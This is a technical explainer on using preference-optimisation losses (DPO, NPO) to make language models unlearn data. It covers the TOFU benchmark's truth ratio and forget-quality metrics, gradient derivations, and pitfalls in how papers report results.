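# Direct preference optimization and KTO as unlearning objectives, and their regularised variants

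## What is unlearning in a language model, and how is it measured?

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Large language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge collections of text. They memorise parts of this text and can repeat them, including private details about a person, pages of a copyrighted novel, or information that would help someone build a weapon. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, which motivates much of the research. Deleting a document from the training collection does not change a model already trained on it, so developers need a way to change the model itself.

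Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO, 2024) began as ways to fit language models to human preferences. Both raise the probability of responses that people like and lower the probability of responses that people dislike. Since 2024 researchers have also used them for unlearning. They treat the answer to be removed as the disliked response, and often use a stock reply such as "I don't know" as the liked one. The known danger is that the model then also claims not to know things it should still know. Whether a remedy helps depends a good deal on the measure used, and the measures in this field are easy to misread.

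### The goal, and why nobody simply retrains

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the unlearning problem in its standard form. The training data consists of a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, which is everything else. The reference model is the model before unlearning, and a frozen copy of it serves as the baseline for measuring how far probabilities have moved. The retrained model is a model trained only on the retain set. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the changed model behaves like the retrained one.

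In practice, researchers narrow "everything else" to a manageable set of examples, usually ones that resemble the forget set. Many papers also use the term "neighbour set" for questions that are similar to those in the forget set but that the model should still answer.

Developers would not need unlearning if they could produce the retrained model on demand, but retraining is expensive. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add that outside auditors could not retrain even if they could afford to, because they cannot access proprietary training data. Someone would also have to find every passage about the person or book in question among trillions of tokens. The work of unlearning is therefore usually required to grow with the size of the forget set rather than the size of the training data.

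The simplest method that meets this requirement is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. Gradient ascent raises the same loss on the forget set, which is meant to roughly reverse the effect of training on that data. But the loss has no upper limit, because an answer's probability can always go lower. The updates therefore continue long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the model starts to produce gibberish. Researchers adopted preference objectives as a replacement because the updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely.

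### Any other answer, or a chosen one

Gradient ascent does not specify what the model should produce instead of the old answer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) call this untargeted unlearning in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Any output is acceptable if it does not leak the forgotten content. In targeted unlearning, the developer specifies the reply, normally a refusal drawn from a list of templates such as "I'm not sure" or "I don't have that information".

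The distinction matters because a retrained model usually makes up an answer instead of refusing. Yuan and colleagues tested a model that had never seen one benchmark's forget set on the questions from that set. GPT-4o, as judge, classed the answers to 74% of the questions as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false. Targeted unlearning is therefore a deliberate departure from the official goal.

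Yuan and colleagues think the departure is worth it because a confident falsehood about a real person can spread and may push that person to publish the truth to correct it. But Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Past* that a refusal can itself reveal that a question belongs to the forget set. If a model answers questions about every minor novelist except one, an outsider can infer that this novelist may be in the forget set. No benchmark score can settle which risk matters more, since that seems to depend on who is likely to probe the model.

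### The TOFU benchmark

Most experiments on preference-based unlearning use TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed it so that producing a retrained model would take little compute. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with details such as birthplace, genre, awards and parents' professions, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because the authors are fictitious, fine-tuning on all 4,000 pairs is the model's only source of the knowledge to be removed. The three tasks are to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, which is 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining authors produces the retrained model.

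The central measurement is the truth ratio. For each question Maini and colleagues have a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same format. If the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", a wrong answer ends in "Romance". They use a paraphrase because the exact wording from training may have an inflated probability. The ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average over wrong answers } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

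where $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is the correct paraphrase, and the exponent (one over the number of tokens) stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long.

Suppose a model trained on facts about Montenegro gives the correct paraphrase a length-adjusted probability of 0.60 and the five wrong answers 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The wrong answers average 0.30, so the truth ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. A model trained without any information about Montenegro might give the paraphrase 0.35 and the wrong answers 0.33 on average, a ratio of about 0.94. The ratio is low when the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, and it approaches 1 as that difference disappears.

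Forget quality then compares the unlearned model with the retrained model over the whole forget set. Computing the truth ratio of every question under each model gives two distributions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap, $D$, between their cumulative curves and converts it into a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is this p-value. By convention, the unlearning counts as meaningful when the p-value is above 0.05, because the test then finds no significant difference between the two models' truth ratios.

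This is an unusual use of a significance test because success means failing to find a difference, but the measure behaves sensibly at the extremes. When Maini and colleagues compared models retrained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, the p-values on forgotten questions ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. Comparing a model trained on all the data with the 90% model gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Model utility covers what the model should keep. It draws on three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forgotten authors: the retain set (other invented authors), real authors, and world facts. On each set there are three scores:

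- the probability of the correct answer;
- ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the reference answer's words that turn up in the model's output in the right order;
- a rescaled truth ratio on which higher is better.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

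The first methods did badly by these standards. None of the four that Maini and colleagues tried, including gradient ascent, reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% task. On the larger tasks, the models with high forget quality were no longer usable.

### Different scores under similar names

Yuan and colleagues also report a "model utility" on TOFU, but they calculate it differently, adding three measures to the original three. Token entropy drops when the output repeats itself. Cosine similarity compares the meaning of the model's output before and after unlearning. The entailment score uses a separate language-inference model to check whether the output and the reference answer agree on the facts. The utility score is the harmonic mean of 18 numbers, from six measures on each of three question sets.

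Their forgetting score, forget efficacy, has even less in common with TOFU's and does not use a retrained model. It is one minus the arithmetic mean of five measures on the forget set (all but token entropy), so it rises as the output moves away from the old answers. A retrained model would not get a perfect score, because its invented answers share words with the true ones. Yuan and colleagues measured an average ROUGE of 0.41 between the two.

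| Score | Questions | Calculation | Compares with a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality (TOFU) | Forget set | p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on truth ratios | Yes |
| Model utility (TOFU) | Retain set, real authors, world facts | Harmonic mean of 9 scores | No |
| Forget efficacy | Forget set | 1 minus the average of 5 scores | No |
| Model utility (18-score version) | Retain set, real authors, world facts | Harmonic mean of 18 scores | No |

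A forget efficacy of 0.8 cannot be compared with a forget quality of 0.8, and utility scores cannot be compared across the two scales either.

Two other benchmarks, RWKU and MUSE, come up often. RWKU, by Jin and colleagues (2024), tests unlearning of real-world knowledge instead of invented facts. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, by Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), describes it as using paraphrased and adversarial questions to probe for remaining knowledge. MUSE, by Shi and colleagues (2024), has a version in which a model learns 29 books and must forget four of them. Its tests include whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data.

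### How a model that knows nothing can score well

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question gets a perfect forgetting score on any measure based on its output. Its answers on the forget set share no words with the old answers, have a different meaning and imply none of the facts. Zhang and colleagues use this case to explain why a forgetting score means little without a utility score.

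Something close to it happens in practice. On the 5% task, Yuan and colleagues trained a model with DPO, using refusals as the preferred responses, and added ordinary training on the retain set to protect what the model should keep. Forget efficacy was 0.82, against 0.53 for the same method on the 1% task, but the utility score was 0.00. On the forget set, ROUGE was 0.001 and the entailment score was zero, which looks like thorough forgetting. However, the retain set scores were almost the same, with ROUGE at 0.006 and entailment again at zero. The model was refusing nearly everything, a failure known as excessive ignorance.

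In that experiment, the old answers in the forget set still had an average probability of 0.49 under the unlearned model. Training had made refusals more likely than the old answers without making the old answers improbable. The truth ratio is useful here because it directly compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, regardless of what the model outputs. A model that has only learned to refuse can still give right answers more probability than wrong ones, and its truth ratios will then differ from those of a retrained model.

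Forget quality can also mislead. Maini and colleagues warn that a model reduced to gibberish may give right and wrong answers the same tiny probability. Its truth ratios can then match the retrained model's, so it passes the test. They again recommend reading the score alongside model utility, on which such a model scores very poorly.

Rezaei and colleagues used a more direct test. They showed GPT-4o the unlearned model's answer and had it pick the closest match among the true answer, several wrong ones, and a retrained model's answer. RMU, a method that interferes with the model's internal representations and often leads to refusals, avoided the true answer on 92% of forget-set questions in the 10% task but matched the retrained model on only 8%. RMU was therefore excellent at suppressing the true answers but poor at imitating a model that had never learned them.

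### How far to trust forget quality

Forget quality, the usual headline metric on TOFU, can change sharply, partly because its p-value depends on the size of the forget set. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) notes that for $n$ questions, the p-value is approximately $2\exp(-nD^2)$, where $D$ is the gap between the two curves. A gap of 0.25 gives a passing p-value of 0.16 on the 40 questions of the 1% task, but about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ on the 400 questions of the 10% task. The widest gap that still passes is roughly 0.30 on the 1% task, 0.14 on the 5% task and 0.10 on the 10% task. A method could therefore produce the same gap on all three tasks and still seem to get much worse as the forget set grows.

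Arithmetic does not explain all the differences in scores. Rezaei and colleagues propose a method that subtracts from the model's weights a direction estimated on an earlier checkpoint, saved before the model was trained on the forget set. Starting from the instruction-tuned checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 0.92, 0.0043 and 0.28 on the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks, so it failed only the 5% task. The share of forget-set questions on which the judge no longer picked the true answer was 0.65 on the 1% task and 0.81 on the other two.

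The ranking of checkpoints also varied between models. On the 10% task with the small model, the instruction-tuned checkpoint outperformed the pretrained one, 0.28 to 0.02. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the pretrained checkpoint did better, 0.64 to 0.04. Rezaei and colleagues call the metric "highly sensitive" and moved it to an appendix.

Forget quality also depends on which reference answer the truth ratio uses. When Cho and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the 1% task, the logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, even though the model still reproduced forget-set answers word for word. The truth ratio uses paraphrased answers to keep the exact training wording from distorting the score, but here the paraphrases hid the fact that the model had retained that wording. When Cho and colleagues used the original answers instead, the figure dropped to −31.05. They give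 these as base-10 logarithms, and a test on 40 questions per model cannot produce a p-value that small, so the direction of the change is safer to rely on than its size.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, found that unlearning results can depend heavily on the random seed of the original training run, and that repeating only the unlearning step does not average this out. Their main evidence comes from image classifiers, but further experiments suggest the same for language models. Fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on TOFU took them about ten minutes, so there is little reason to rely on a single run at that scale.

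The metric still has some value. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) introduced a test of the metrics themselves, which measures how well a score separates 30 models trained with the forget data from 30 trained without it. In a test of this kind, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports 0.947 for the truth ratio, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The truth ratio remained reliable when the model's weights were compressed, but did badly (0.234 out of 1) when unlearned models were briefly retrained on the forget set. For models that handle images as well as text, *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) reports that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test separated the groups best of 13 metrics.

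So the test detects whether a model has seen the data, but the exact p-value is much less informative, and comparing p-values across forget sets of different sizes is almost uninformative. Even within one task, it helps to check which version of a score a paper used. For instance, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports a truth ratio on TOFU that follows OpenUnlearning's formula rather than the original one.

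## How does direct preference optimization become a forgetting objective?

Developers often improve a chat model's responses using comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Until 2023, the standard way to use these choices was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers trained a separate reward model to predict which response people would pick, then trained the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one loss, computed on the pairs of responses, could replace both steps. Unlearning researchers kept that loss but changed what goes into the pairs, so some of what the derivation establishes for human preferences no longer holds.

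### From a reward to a loss

The second step of RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

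This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ and writing out the divergence turns it into minimising the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$. Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, the best model is $\pi^*$ itself.

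Suppose a model has only two possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum multiplies the second response's probability by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and rescaling then gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the second response ends up with probability 0.9996. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move far from the reference.

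For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

They then used the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters, and both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the term cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, each reward reduces to $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the log of a response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model:

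$$h_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Asking for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The reward model has disappeared, and $\beta h_\theta(y)$ stands in its place. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward.

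### Making the refusal the preferred response

In unlearning there are no human raters. For each question $x$ in the forget set, the developer declares the original answer $y_f$ the dispreferred response and a refusal template $y_{\text{idk}}$, such as "I don't know", the preferred one. (Other replies can fill the preferred slot, including invented answers.) It is convenient to give the difference between the two log-ratios a name, the margin:

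$$m = h_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}) - h_\theta(y_f)$$

For one question, the unlearning loss and its gradient are then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_f|x)\big]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which raises the refusal's log-probability and lowers the old answer's. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales each step. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the factor is 0.5. It shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues considered this factor important because language models could degenerate when trained without it. Gradient ascent, when used for unlearning, has no such factor to shrink its steps as training proceeds.

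The original loss does not have the leading factor of $1/\beta$. Zhang and colleagues use this factor for their DPO baselines, while Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) use $2/\beta$ in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. The figures below compare the three versions at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Scaling | Loss at the start | Gradient weight at the start | Gradient weight at margin 40 |
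|---|---|---|---|
| None (original DPO) | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.0018 |
| $1/\beta$ | 6.93 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| $2/\beta$ | 13.86 | 1 | 0.036 |

The choice of scaling hardly matters for DPO alone, because AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradients. But it matters when a developer adds a second loss to protect the retain set. With the same weight on that second loss, the forgetting part counts twenty times as much under the $2/\beta$ scaling as under the original one. A reader can therefore compare loss values and loss weights from different papers only after checking which version each paper used.

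### The loss can fall while the old answer stays put

The loss depends on the two log-ratios only through the margin. A model can reach a given margin by making the refusal more likely, the old answer less likely, or both, and the loss is the same in each case.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the loss uses the $1/\beta$ scaling. Before unlearning, a refusal template has a log-probability of −60 after a question about a forgotten author, and the old answer has −5. Training raises the refusal to −20 and leaves the old answer at −5. The refusal's log-ratio is now 40 and the old answer's is 0, so $\beta m = 4$. The loss has dropped from 6.93 to 0.18, and the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.018. Training on this question has nearly stopped, even though the old answer is as likely as before.

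| What changes | Refusal | Old answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal rises | −60 → −20 | −5 → −5 | 40 | 0.18 |
| Only the old answer falls | −60 → −60 | −5 → −45 | 40 | 0.18 |
| Both fall, the old answer further | −60 → −70 | −5 → −55 | 40 | 0.18 |

If only the old answer's probability falls, it shrinks by a factor of about $10^{17}$, which most people would call forgetting. Yet the loss is the same for this model as for the one whose old answer kept its probability. If the probabilities of the old answer and the refusal both fall, the model has become less likely to give the refusal it was supposed to learn, and other outputs must have gained the lost probability.

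In this example, the refusal is at −20 and the old answer is at −5, so the old answer is still about three million times more likely than that refusal. The loss measures how far each response has moved from its own starting point rather than which response is more likely, so a large margin does not guarantee that the model refuses.

DPO tends to raise the probability of the refusal before it lowers that of the old answer, and a short calculation suggests why. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. This derivative is 0.01 for each token of a well-memorised answer if those tokens have probability 0.99, and 0.99 for a refusal token with probability 0.01. DPO applies the same weight to both responses, so early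 updates mostly raise the refusal's probability, and the weight may already be small by the time the old answer's probability would start to fall. This pattern fits the 5% run by Yuan and colleagues, in which the model switched to refusals while the old answers kept an average probability of 0.49.

The gradient weight falls more slowly as the margin grows when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\beta = 0.5$, a margin of 8 lowers the weight to 0.018. With $\beta = 0.01$, raising the refusal's log-probability from −60 to −20 only lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.40. Even raising it to zero, the maximum, would leave the weight at 0.35, and most of the remaining pressure would go toward making the old answer less likely. A smaller $\beta$ should therefore produce more actual forgetting, but the weight would do less to limit the updates.

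The usual $\beta$ of 0.1 comes from preference training, where Rafailov and colleagues used it by default (they used 0.5 for summarisation). There is little reason to expect the same value to suit unlearning. When Zhang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for DPO on a small synthetic classification problem, they chose 0.1 when the forget and retain examples lay far apart, and 5 when both came from the same distribution.

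### The KL penalty gives less protection than it seems to

There are two reasons to doubt that DPO keeps the unlearned model close to the reference model, even though it is derived from an optimization problem with a KL penalty.

In an unlearning dataset, the refusal is always preferred to the old answer. Human raters usually disagree, and the Bradley-Terry model turns their disagreement into a finite difference in reward. If 73% of people prefer one response, for example, the difference is about 1. A preference that holds every time requires an infinite difference, so the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin, and where the model stops depends on the shrinking gradient and the training schedule. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, and that it tends to overfit when preferences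 are deterministic. Both problems apply to unlearning, because its preferences are deterministic and training never reaches the optimum.

The loss contains only forget-set questions, so it never compares the trained model with the reference model on a question about another author or the capital of France. If the updates that teach the model to refuse questions about one author also teach it to refuse questions about everyone else, the loss does not change. Most researchers therefore add a retain loss or a retain KL term, either of which is computed on the retain set.

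The choice of reference model also affects what the margin measures. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark for forgetting people in text and images, replaces the usual reference with a model already fine-tuned on refusals. If training starts from that same model, refusals are already likely and have little room to rise. A refusal with a starting log-probability of −2 can add at most 2 to the margin, and any further increase has to come from making the old answer less likely. This seems an easy way to shift training towards suppressing the old answer, although the model has by then already learned to refuse.

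### What TOFU called "preference optimization"

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, credit the TOFU paper with pioneering DPO for unlearning. The TOFU paper itself does not bear this out. One of the four baselines that Maini and colleagues tested does have the name "preference optimization", and they describe it as inspired by DPO, but its loss is

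$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idk}} = \underbrace{-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)}_{\text{forget-set questions}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}_{\text{retain-set questions}}$$

averaged over the examples and their tokens. This is ordinary supervised training. The developer relabels each forget-set question with one of about 100 refusals and trains on the result, together with a sample of the retain set. There is no reference model, no $\beta$, and no term for the old answer. Maini and colleagues did try the original DPO loss, found it "unstable and difficult to optimize", and used the supervised one instead.

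Later papers give the two methods incompatible names. Zhang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues call the supervised method IDK and keep it separate from DPO, as does *SEPS* (2025). Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay What Matters*, list TOFU's "PO" and DPO as two baselines. Mekala and colleagues coined the name IdkPO for true DPO with a refusal as the preferred response, but attributed it to Maini and colleagues. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) also uses IdkPO for true DPO, with 100 refusal sentences and the $1/\beta$ scaling. *OpenUnlearning* has the clearest names, IdkNLL for the supervised loss (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood) and IdkDPO for the DPO loss, and *AI Engram* (2026) has adopted them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) still confuses the two methods, describing TOFU's IDK method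 as using DPO.

| | Supervised training on refusals | DPO with a refusal preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Names in use | IDK, IDK+RT, IdkNLL, TOFU's "preference optimization" or PO | DPO, IdkDPO, IdkPO, sometimes IDK |
| Effect on the refusal | Raises it | Raises it |
| Direct effect on the old answer | None | Lowers it |
| Reference model and $\beta$ | No | Yes |
| When the push fades | As the refusal becomes near-certain | As the margin grows |

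The formula shows which method a paper used, since only DPO's has a sigmoid and a reference model. However, the IdkDPO formula in *OpenUnlearning* has a minus sign in front of the refusal's log-ratio, and implementing it as printed would train the model to avoid refusing. This is presumably a misprint, because Mekala and colleagues give the same loss with the correct sign.

Maini and colleagues found that under their "preference optimization", utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then recovered as forget quality declined. Their method was supervised training on refusals, so this result is weak evidence about DPO.

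DPO's use of the old answer as the rejected response also affects how much the model forgets. Supervised training lowers the old answer's probability only to the extent that the refusal takes probability away from it. In the synthetic problem, Zhang and colleagues gave both methods random labels in place of refusals, added a retain loss to each, and measured the KL divergence between the retrained and unlearned models on 200 forget examples. When the forget and retain data were far apart, DPO brought the divergence below 0.005 within 1,200 steps, and supervised training did not.

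Mekala and colleagues found a much larger gap on TOFU's 10% task, using invented answers as the preferred responses. Forget quality was 0.74 with the full DPO loss, $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ when they removed the term for the old answer, and $2.2 \times 10^{-15}$ with supervised training on the invented answers alone. Neither paper includes the same ablation with refusals on TOFU, but it would be surprising if refusals reversed the result.

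### The DPO baselines in Zhang and colleagues' experiments

Many later comparisons refer to the three DPO baselines that Zhang and colleagues ran on TOFU in 2024. Plain DPO uses only the forget set, with refusals as the preferred responses. DPO+RT adds the loss on the retain set, and DPO+KL adds a KL term on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ for all three, which they say is commonly recognised as the best value in most cases, and they do not report tuning it on TOFU.

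Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the invented authors for five epochs (passes through the data). They then ran unlearning for ten epochs over the forget set, using the AdamW optimiser, a batch size of 32 and a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which is ten times the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for preference training with a different optimiser. On the 1% task, the 40 questions fill little more than one batch, so ten epochs take only ten to twenty updates; the 10% task takes about 125. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds. Their main comparison shows each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which favours methods that later deteriorate.

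Even so, none of the three DPO baselines reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 5% or 10% task. Mekala and colleagues used nominally the same objective as DPO+RT, on the same type of model and also for ten epochs, but their version passed all three tasks, with forget quality of 0.60, 0.18 and 0.37 on the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks. Its model utility was between 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.62 before unlearning.

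They searched a grid of settings for every method and chose the best by forget quality and utility, the same scores they reported, so their results probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are. They also used the $2/\beta$ scaling, which doubles the weight of forgetting relative to a retain loss of fixed weight. The two papers do not show which of these differences mattered. It seems that a failure of DPO at the default settings is weak evidence against the objective itself, and that a comparison between a tuned new method and an untuned DPO baseline deserves some suspicion.

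## What changes when only the unwanted answer is used?

DPO's loss can fall because refusals become more likely, even if the old answer stays just as likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, removes the refusal from the loss, so the loss can fall only if the old answer becomes less likely. Gradient ascent has the same property, and it severely damages the model. NPO is therefore useful only to the extent that its updates shrink before they do the same damage.

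### Why gradient ascent collapses

Gradient ascent minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_f|x)\big]$$

over the forget set, and this quantity has no lower bound. Cutting an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9. Cutting it again to one in a billion lowers the loss by another 6.9, although no user would notice any difference.

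Under gradient ascent, the gradient also does not shrink once the model has forgotten the answer. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so it is about a hundred times larger for a token with almost no probability than for one with a probability of 0.99. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) identifies this imbalance as a central flaw of the method. Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient also persists in a linear classifier. When the model gives the true label almost no probability, the gradient for that label's weights is roughly the input vector, and it stays that size at every later step.

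In Zhang and colleagues' TOFU runs, model utility quickly dropped to zero, while forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth update, with or without a retain loss. They found no pattern that would predict when the peak comes, which makes it hard for a developer to stop training there. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example of the end state, in which a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with gradient ascent answered a question about an invented author's parents by repeating "always" until it reached its length limit.

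*Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent can make the final layer's weights and gradients grow without limit. In its experiments, the weights grew excessively even with an added retain loss, which trains the model on the retain set in the ordinary way.

Besides causing collapse, gradient ascent can stall or oscillate when the training examples pull the weights in similar directions, according to *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026). It then damages retained knowledge and barely affects the forget set. Zhang and colleagues think that a model has to move away from its starting point to forget, but they object to how fast gradient ascent moves it.

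### Deleting the preferred response

With the $2/\beta$ scaling, the DPO loss for one question is $-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta(y_{\text{idk}})-h_\theta(y_f)]\big)$. Zhang and colleagues delete the first log-ratio and keep the second:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta h_\theta(y_f)\big)\Big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

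At $\beta = 0.1$ the NPO loss starts at 13.86. It approaches zero as the old answer becomes less likely, and is never negative. In the earlier example where only the refusal became more likely, DPO training nearly stopped, but the NPO loss would stay at 13.86 because the old answer's log-ratio is still zero.

The gradient differs from that of gradient ascent by a single factor:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_f|x)\big], \qquad W = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(y_f)\big)$$

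The weight $W$ is 1 at the start, so the first NPO update is identical to a gradient ascent update. With $\beta = 0.1$, once an answer's log-ratio has fallen to −40, $W$ is $2\sigma(-4) = 0.036$, so the gradient on that answer is less than 4% of what gradient ascent would apply.

| Log-ratio of the old answer | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta=0.01$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | NPO, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
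| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| −40 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.036 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For small $\beta$, $\log(1+e^{\beta h})$ is approximately $\log 2 + \beta h/2$, so the loss is approximately $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + h$. The first term does not depend on the weights, and $h$ differs from the gradient ascent loss only by the reference model's log-probability, which is also fixed.

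With $\beta = 1$, training nearly stops once the answer has become about 150 times less likely. That is a small change for a whole sentence, because a 20-token sentence reaches it when each token's probability drops by a little over a fifth. $\beta$ therefore controls how deep the forgetting goes before the updates fade. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compared the gradients of NPO and gradient ascent and found that NPO forgets more weakly but does less harm to what the model should keep.

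### The divergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves away from the starting model far more slowly than gradient ascent. The setting is binary logistic regression, in which the model gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(\langle x,\theta\rangle)$. The theorem assumes that

- there are no more forget examples than input dimensions ($n_f \le d$), and the matrix $XX^\top$ is invertible, where the rows of $X$ are the forget inputs;
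- the starting weights and the inputs have bounded length, and no input is close to zero;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with every inner product between two of them at most a constant divided by $n_f$.

The theorem measures distance by how much the model's scores on the forget examples have changed. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, and up to constants, that distance is

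$$\text{gradient ascent: } \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n_f}}, \qquad\qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n_f}\,\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{C\,\eta t}{n_f}\Big)$$

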